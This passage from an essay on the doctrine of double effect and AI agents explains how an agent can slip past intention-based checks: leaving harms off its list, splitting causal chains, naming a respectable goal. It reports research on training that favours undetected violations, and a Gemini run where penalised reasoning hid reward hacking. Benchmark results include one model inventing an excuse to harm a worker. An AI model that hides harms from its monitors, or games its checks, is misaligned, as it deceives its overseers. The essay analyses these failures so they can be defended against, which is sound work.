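The agent could leave the illness off the list and say that it intends to house the family. The plan would then meet condition 2, but condition 4 would still forbid it, because that condition depends on the equations and not on the list. Omission works better when the harm doesn't help achieve the goal. For example, the car that likes killing dogs would pass every condition if it left the dog's death off its list.

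Splitting the harm from the event the agent needs gets past condition 4 as well. The agent adds a neutral fact, "the apartment is too cold to live in", and rewrites two equations:

- too cold := heating off
- ill := too cold
- vacant := too cold

If we force the illness to be false, the tenant still leaves because of the cold. The plan would fail Condition 2 if the illness were still listed as an intention, but the illness no longer has any role in the plan, so leaving it off the list looks reasonable. The plan then meets all five conditions. Dennis and Fisher made the same edit to the lamps, which turns a harm from a step toward the goal into a side effect.

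In the tenant's case, the edit may also be false. It implies that he would have left even if he had remained healthy, but someone who knows him might say he would have put on a second sweater and stayed. Evidence about causes can refute a false equation, but the split on the footbridge is accurate, so only a theory of closeness could rule it out.

Finally, the agent could keep the original equations and name another end, such as saving energy. Condition 2 holds because the illness is not on the list, and condition 3 holds because saving energy is good. The plan fails condition 4 in the causal agency models because the illness leads to housing for the family, and these models count any benefit of a harm. It passes condition 4 in the later planning version because the agent would still save energy without the illness, and this version counts only the agent's goals.

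The narrower version avoids false alarms such as the niece's inheritance, but it relies on the agent to say truthfully what its goals are.

| What the agent says | Condition 2 | Condition 4, any benefit | Condition 4, stated goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It omits the illness from its intentions | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| It also separates the illness from the cold | Holds | Holds | Holds |
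| It says it wants to save energy | Holds | Fails | Holds |

Condition 5 holds in every row, but it is too lenient in the last one. The agent denies that it is trying to house the family, yet the +5 for housing them still helps to justify the illness. If only stated ends counted toward the total, it would be 1 − 2 = −1 and the plan would fail. The total would also be −1 if the agent deleted the family from the model to avoid the broader version of condition 4. Counting only stated ends would block only weak excuses, because an energy saving worth 3 would still pass.

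### Selection without a plan to deceive

Training can teach an agent to relabel harm even if the agent doesn't understand any of this. Suppose that developers reward the agent when it houses the family and a program checking the five conditions accepts its description. Early in training, the descriptions vary by chance, and the program accepts only the one in ten that separate the illness from the cold. If each round of training doubles the odds that the agent gives an accepted description, those odds rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9 in ten rounds, and the agent then gives an accepted description more than 99% of the time.

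The agent never has to compare a true description with a false one and choose the false one. Training could also teach it to leave the tenant alone and find the family another apartment, which is what the developers want. Which habit it learns depends on how often it tries each one and how reliably each leads to reward.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule brings more expected reward even after penalties, training can favor treating the rule as an obstacle to get around instead of as evidence of what the people who wrote it wanted. For example, suppose a mission is worth 10, the agent can complete it only by breaking a rule, and the monitor catches one violation in five and deducts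 30. Breaking the rule then earns 10 − 30/5 = 4 on average, while obeying it earns 0.

Baum argues that training can favor motivated reasoning in the same way, even if nobody grades the reasoning. For example, if the building's agent reasons that the illness is only a side effect, then turns off the heating and gets the reward, training reinforces both the reasoning and the action.

This is an argument about incentives, and the strength of the effect in practice has to be measured. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for quantifying why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. It could in principle apply to a habit of describing harms as side effects.

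### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google has reported what happened when a penalty fell on a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote while thinking. Developers call such shortcuts *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

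| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the model's words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in talk, but weaker evidence about why the hacking itself increased, because the comparison covers only what the model wrote.

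The result bears directly on condition 2. If developers penalize an agent whenever its stated intentions include a harm, the agent can most easily avoid the penalty by leaving the harm out of the statement. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The same policy would make sense for a list of intentions, which inspectors could read but developers would not use in training. The developers would then lose one obvious way of teaching the agent better intentions.

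But the run was small, was not part of any production model, and did not involve double effect. The unmentioned hacks resemble the omitted illness, but they don't show a model splitting a harm in two or inventing a respectable goal. They also don't show that the model meant to hide anything, because a penalty on certain words can make those words rarer even if the model has no such intention. Even at the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so it remained useful to a monitor.

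A model's stated reasons can be incomplete even without a penalty of this kind. At the start of Google's run, the model already left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that a model's written reasoning can omit what it is thinking.

### Pascal and Anscombe on redirected intentions

People accused each other of relabeling harm as a side effect long before machine learning. Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* attack the Jesuit casuists, theologians who ruled on whether particular acts were sins. In *Letter VII* (1656), a friendly monk explains their "grand method of directing the intention", which lets a man do something forbidden as long as he chooses a permissible end. For instance, he may draw his sword on someone who has slapped him if he intends to protect his honor, but not if he intends to kill for revenge.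 A son may look forward to his father's death if he is thinking of the inheritance and bears his father no ill will.

The monk's best example is a duel. A gentleman whom others would call a coward for refusing a challenge may go to the appointed place, as long as he intends only to defend himself if someone attacks him there. The justification is that there is nothing wrong with "taking a stroll in expectation of meeting a person". The narrator points out that this ruling permits the duel but is carefully worded to avoid calling it one.

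Law and Religion Forum (2015) presents this letter and the one before it as attacks on the doctrine of double effect, which it describes as the idea that a person may do something evil if his state of mind is not culpable. That description leaves out the conditions on means and proportion, and the means condition rules out some of the monk's cases. One of his authorities says that a man who has been slapped stays in disgrace until he has wiped off the insult with his enemy's blood. If so, the killing is his means of restoring his honor, whatever intention he chooses.

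The stroll is harder to rule out under the doctrine. The gentleman saves his reputation by turning up, whether or not his opponent does, so the fight is not a means to saving it. Only the proportionality condition forbids the stroll, because a reputation is worth less than a life. But one of the casuists holds that honor is worth more than life. An agent that could set its own utilities could get around the condition in the same way.

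Pascal was a hostile critic and his monk is a comic character, but Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who defended the doctrine, made much the same complaint. *War and Murder* (Anscombe, 1961) argues that the distinction between intended and foreseen effects is essential to Christian ethics, but that its abuse has corrupted Catholic thought just as its denial has corrupted non-Catholic thought. She thought Catholics had failed to object to the killing of innocent people in war because of "double-think about double effect".

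Anscombe blamed a mistaken theory of the mind. In a passage reprinted in First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, she says philosophers since the seventeenth century had treated an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will. On that theory, you can make any action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you intend. An agent does the same when it fills in its own list of intentions in a causal agency model.

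In her own examples, Anscombe pays more attention to what a person chooses to do. Like Aquinas, she allows a private citizen to kill an attacker in self-defense without aiming at his death, but not to lay poison for him or set a lethal trap. Whatever the person who lays poison tells himself, it is hard to see what the poison is for except to kill. Anscombe admits that the distinction is sometimes fine, and asks what the intention in such a killing could be other than a mere wish.

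### Harms that someone else defines

One defense is to have people other than the agent decide which facts count as harms, how finely to divide events, and which equations connect them. If their list of harms included "a tenant has been driven out of his home", separating the illness from the cold would no longer help the agent, because the family gets the apartment only if the tenant leaves.

The people who write the list will make mistakes of their own. In the smart home, leaving makes people safe. If the list counted leaving home as a harm, condition 4 would forbid the house to evacuate anyone, even in daylight. The people writing the list would have to distinguish driving a tenant out from getting him out of a fire, and then deal with the next exception. Dennis and Fisher's original mistake was also of this kind, since people, not the house, decided that lit lamps were bad.

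A related idea puts more weight on condition 1, which forbids acts that are bad in themselves. Murphy, in *The Principle of Double Effect*, argues that this condition concerns types of act and that evil types are easy to find. He also criticizes the tendency to treat intention as purely psychological. If "freezing someone out of his home" is a forbidden type, the agent's stated intentions don't matter. But someone still has to assign each act to a type, and the agent will say that it only adjusted a thermostat, just as the gentleman could say that he only went for a stroll.

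If developers also train the agent against the list, extending it each time they catch a new description, they reward whatever descriptions it still misses. Baum expects better monitors to lead to a "cat-and-mouse game" of this sort. The list would stay effective for longer if developers used it only for checking and kept it out of the reward.

### Checking what the agent would do otherwise

If the building's agent says that it turned off the heating to save energy, we can test this by finding the family another apartment. An agent that wanted to save energy would leave the heating off. If it turns the heating back on, it probably wanted to free the apartment. We could also give the tenant a small heater, so that the cold no longer makes him ill, and watch whether the agent looks for another way to get him to leave. Sometimes the ordinary record is enough, because an agent that wanted to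 save energy should be just as reluctant to heat the apartment once the family has moved in.

These tests ignore what the agent says about itself, so a well-chosen description doesn't help it. They have to be run in simulation, because running them in a real building would repeatedly leave tenants freezing. Baum warns that an agent able to tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training, and a simulated building may be easy to recognize. Changing the agent's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did with models' beliefs about graders, might help but can also fail.

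A program with explicit rules allows a more thorough check. Dennis and Fisher used model checking, which searches every situation a model can describe, to try to confirm that the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night. In an earlier project, they gave a robot's decision module every possible ranking of two or three candidate tasks under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They proved that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or the second. They note that this proof shows that the program follows its ranking, but not whether the ranking reflects what people value. For the same reason, searching every combination of the listed facts will never find a harm that the agent left off the list.

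Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could keep rechecking itself against standard scenarios and report any result that looks wrong. For the building's agent, one scenario could be a tenant who is in the way. The agent would have to leave his heating on, however it described turning it off.

### Limits on foreseen harm

The last defense forbids the agent from causing certain harms it can foresee, such as serious illness, regardless of what it intends. Causing the tenant's illness breaks this rule under every description in the table, because each one still includes the prediction that he will fall ill. To get around the rule, the agent would have to deny that prediction, which a doctor could check.

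Dennis and Fisher describe a crewless aircraft that ranks its principles, with harm to people as the worst violation, and picks the emergency landing that breaks the fewest and least serious ones. It will land on an empty road only if no empty field is available. The ranking doesn't take the aircraft's intentions into account, so it has no intentions to misreport.

A limit on foreseen harm abandons the doctrine's distinction between turning the trolley and pushing the man. Each act causes one foreseen death, so a limit that forbids the push also forbids the switch. The same problem affects a rule that counts every foreseen harm as intended, which Anscombe says is roughly how English law was usually understood. That rule would even forbid the repaired smart home from evacuating at night, because the electricity bill is a foreseeable harm.

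A milder requirement is to keep foreseen harm as low as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take on extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. The building's agent would have to save energy elsewhere, perhaps by dimming the lobby lights, or pay for the tenant's heating and accept a smaller saving. This requirement works fairly well for detecting a false claim that harm was only a side effect, because an agent whose aim was to save energy would have little reason to refuse. It doesn't help in the footbridge case, where the agent has no less harmful way to save the five.

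Even Pascal's casuists had a limit of this kind. They taught that a man may in theory kill someone for slandering him, but advised against it in practice because so many killings would harm the state. The monk explains that otherwise "we should very shortly depopulate the country". The narrator is appalled that they forbid it only as a matter of policy. Their limit is also much too high, because it depends on the total number of deaths and would allow any single slanderer to be killed.

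How much a strict limit hinders an agent depends on its job. A building manager hardly ever has to choose between one person's life and five others', so a ban on causing foreseeable serious illness would rarely interfere with its work. A system that assigns ambulances after an earthquake makes such choices all day and, under a similar ban, might be unable to send an ambulance anywhere.

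## The switch and the footbridge put to current AI systems

A rule that takes only a state sequence as input gets the same input for the switch and the footbridge. A language model gets a description, which can include the causal fact that the sequence omits. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave four models a footbridge prompt explaining that the pushed person's "body will stop the trolley". The impossibility proof doesn't apply to such a prompt, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model draws the distinction.

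Most models in recent tests permit the switch and reject the push. It is harder to show that this is because the push uses someone as a means, since the push also involves physical contact and both stories are famous.

### Seven wordings of the switch and four of the footbridge

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was more likely than the non-reasoning GPT-4o to endorse sacrificing one person to save five. Himmelreich repeated the test in March 2026 with two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. Each model answered the original wording of each dilemma 1,000 times. In a second experiment, each model answered seven wordings of the switch and four of the footbridge, 100 times per wording.

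The original wording names the Trolley Problem without describing it, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and demands a yes or no. This table gives the share of answers in the second experiment that endorsed the switch, followed by the share that endorsed the push:

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14%, 0% | 100%, 7% | 100%, 2% | 86%, 5% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14%, 0% | 88%, 0% | 100%, 2% | 94%, 6% |
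| Full description of the case | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 71% | 94%, 43% |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99%, 0% | 100%, 92% | 100%, 53% | 97%, 9% |

In the runs behind GPT-4o's 14%, the model answered no only 17% of the time and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer, so the figure doesn't mean that it opposed the switch.

The other three wordings were used only for the switch. With a full description and the answers reversed, every model endorsed the switch at least 98% of the time. When asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o endorsed it 38% of the time, up from 14% under the original wording, while the other three models endorsed it at least 96% of the time. When asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" in 91% of runs, contradicting its other answers.

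The doctrine is about permissibility, so the last row of the table is the most relevant. In that row, GPT-4o and o3 separate the two cases almost completely, o3-mini does so about half the time, and GPT-4o-mini permits both. GPT-4o-mini nearly always answered no to "Should I push?", which is not strictly inconsistent, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

The full description makes explicit that the person's body stops the trolley, so a model that applied the means condition should have become no more willing to push. But among o3-mini's clear answers, the share endorsing the push rose from 2 of 14 with the original wording to 71 of 100 with the full description. For o3, it rose from 5 of 45 to 43 of 70. The full description also makes explicit that five people would live, which may have had more influence than the causal detail.

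GPT-4o endorsed throwing the switch in 30% of runs on March 5 but only 14% on March 14, even though the model version and prompt were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software it runs around the model. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence about newer ones.

### Five newer models and the loop

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five newer models, with and without extended reasoning. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. Without extended reasoning, the verdicts on three trolley cases were:

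| Model | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| GPT-5.5 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The loop is the most informative of the three cases because the agent uses the man's body without touching him. Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the doctrine's verdict on every case. DeepSeek and Qwen agreed with Thomson and the small majority of people who permitted Ned's action. Gemini's verdicts are consistent with counting lives. Adding Oscar's case, where a weight behind the man stops the train, would help show whether Claude and GPT-5.5 rejected the loop case because the agent uses the man or just because the trolley is sent around a loop.

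Extended reasoning changed few verdicts. Claude and Gemini each changed one in 100, GPT-5.5 changed six, DeepSeek eight and Qwen nine. With reasoning on, all five models still agreed about the switch, but Madur doesn't give separate results for the footbridge and the loop. Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens, or pieces of words, per answer and Qwen's averaged 2,639, so the comparison barely tests how longer reasoning would affect Claude's verdicts.

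The models' explanations resemble the doctrine's reasoning. Claude objected that pushing the stranger uses them as "a mere means to an end". GPT-5.5, asked only about the switch, added that the worker is not used as a means as directly as in "some other trolley variants". The scenario mentions no other variants, so GPT-5.5 evidently drew on what it learned about trolley problems in training. Madur warns that models may have memorized the standard answers to such cases.

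Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, use the term "facsimile problem" for the general difficulty that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Madur's results give a further reason not to rely on the explanations, because in all five models extended reasoning changed the ethical theory named as the basis for the verdict more often than it changed the verdict.

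These models were steadier than Himmelreich's when the wording changed. Each gave both descriptions the same verdict in at least nine of ten equivalent pairs. The exceptions included a transplant case, where at least one model's verdict changed with the wording.

### "Personal" harm in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds the contrast between the switch and the push into its test. It presents 98 small grid worlds in which a reinforcement-learning agent can pull levers and push people, animals or robots. A designer ranks the norms that the agent should follow. One ranking puts "avoid personal harm", meaning harm caused by a push, above "minimize harm".

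In one world, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can divert it toward three others or push one person in front of it. Rosen and colleagues give the higher norm a weight of 200 and the lower norm a weight of 1. If *p* is 1 when a push causes harm and 0 otherwise, the score is:

[200 × (1 − p) + (1 − deaths/5)] / 201

| Action | Deaths | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 | 0.995 |
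| Pull the lever | 3 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Push one person | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |

This norm is better than a ban on pushing, because it lets the agent shove someone out of danger. But it doesn't track whether the harm is a means:

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent pushes someone** | Footbridge: the doctrine and the norm both forbid it | The agent barges past a man to reach the lever, and he falls to his death: only the norm forbids it |
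| **The agent pulls a lever** | A trapdoor drops a man in front of the trolley: only the doctrine forbids it | Switch: neither forbids it |

Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that the switch and the footbridge also differ in causation and responsibility. In their appendix, they suggest a norm against using a person as a means (for the loop) and one based on intention (for the trapdoor), though the benchmark doesn't necessarily include either. Such a norm would be hard to implement because the function that detects violations takes a single run as input. In the technician's case, it would have to return the same result for both wirings unless the designer wrote a different function for each or recorded the wiring in the run.

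The agents' scores measure how well they follow the norms that the designer supplied. These are averages over versions with people, animals and robots:

| Agent | Push only | Push or switch | Switch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.508 | 0.467 | 0.297 |
| Learns from the task reward alone | 0.520 | 0.413 | 0.037 |
| Learns under a limit on moral cost | 0.764 | 0.704 | 0.890 |
| Learns from the reward minus moral cost | 0.889 | 0.931 | 0.935 |

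The first two columns use the ranking that puts personal harm first, while the third counts only the number harmed. Training on moral cost clearly helps. But an agent that had learned only never to push a person would do very well in the first column's human cases, even if it could not recognize when harm is used as a means.

### "Direct physical" harm in CORDA

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) turned this approach into 90 written dilemmas for language models. The corresponding rule prohibits "direct physical harm to humans". They tested ten small and medium-sized models, first without a ranking of rules and then with instructions to follow a ranking.

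All ten models pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. Nine declined to push in more than half of runs, even when instructed to minimize the number of people harmed. Without instructions, nine models' choices across the benchmark best fit a ranking that puts direct harm first. Singh and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to avoid answers associated with harm, which can look like commitment to a moral principle.

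As with MoralityGym, comparing the push with the switch can't separate physical contact from using someone as a means. CORDA's lifeboat case, in which saving the others requires throwing one person overboard, is more useful. The models became entirely unwilling to follow the instruction, as they did when a surgeon had to kill a patient for organs. But in the lifeboat, as in the overloaded boat of the causal agency models, the victim's death does nothing to save the others.

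The lifeboat result therefore fits an aversion to direct physical harm better than it fits the means condition. It is also compatible with Quinn's version of the doctrine, since the crew deliberately removes the man for its own purposes. The stories also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Instructions had a limited effect, raising the models' average scores by 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. With instructions, the averages ranged from 0.841 for Command-R 7B to 0.924 for Gemma 4 26B. Depending on the model, 14.0% to 27.4% of choices were wrong both with and without instructions.

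CORDA also counts a refusal to answer as a choice to do nothing. This matters little for nine of the models, which refused less than 2.6% of the time, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 19% of prompts. If Himmelreich had used the same scoring, o3-mini would have been counted as declining to push in 98% of runs under the original wording, although it said no in only 12%.

### Changing only the causal role

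A better test would keep the physical act the same and change only whether the harm causes the benefit. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) comes close with a method called OffTheRails, which generates new dilemmas from causal templates. In one template, the action causes the harm, which causes the benefit; in the other, the action causes both separately. These are the same two structures as the three-fact models, where the equation for the rescue was either s := d or s := a.

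The method also independently varies whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent acts or fails to act. A model is less likely to have memorized the answers because the method generates unfamiliar stories. The models available in 2024 are long out of date, so the design is now more useful than the original results.

*MoCa* (2023) likewise treats the causal role of a harm and the agent's personal involvement as separate factors, while tests that use only the two famous cases cannot separate them. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) calls the contrast between the lever and the footbridge the clearest evidence that models reproduce the structure of familiar human judgments. But it describes the footbridge as "personal and intentional", so the evidence doesn't show which of these features the models respond to.

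The technician's case would work well as a test because two prompts could be identical except for a sentence stating whether the button or the technician's body cuts the trolley's power. If a model's answers across many such pairs consistently permitted the act when the button cuts the power and forbade it when the body does, neither physical contact nor the fame of the story could easily explain the difference.

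### When the agent supplies the description

Even a model that passed this test would depend on the description it was given. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing tests for relying on prepackaged scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features. Outside a test, someone has to select those features, and that may be the agent whose conduct is in question.

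An agent could influence the verdict without saying anything false. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They reworded the scenarios while keeping the available actions and main outcomes the same. Some versions stated the benefit of breaking the rule, for example by adding "to prevent greater loss of life". Others described the victims' suffering vividly or made the victims members of the agent's family.

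These changes typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect. Models that initially followed the rules more strictly shifted about as much as the others. Spelling out the benefit also moved people's answers by about 8 points in a survey of 132 people. The agent that turned off a tenant's heating could therefore improve its chances just by dwelling on the family that needed his apartment.

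Models can also miss changes that matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment that changed the meaning of scenarios by altering a few words, or even one letter. In one pair, a person cuts off an elder's beard either "to shame him" or "to shave him", so only the purpose differs. In another, someone pays off debts before buying either things for themselves or food for their children. When the children went without food, people's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

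A model may also invent its own excuse. In one CORDA scenario, Command-R 7B had instructions to treat harm to humans as worse than harm to robots, but it chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots. Its stated reason was that the robots could help rescue people in the future.

Sauter and Schirmer found that they could make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity while it answered. Reducing this sensitivity might make it harder for an agent to sway the model's verdict by emphasizing benefits. But the model also depends on the description to determine whether a harm is a means, so developers would have to check that the adjustment didn't make it ignore that information.
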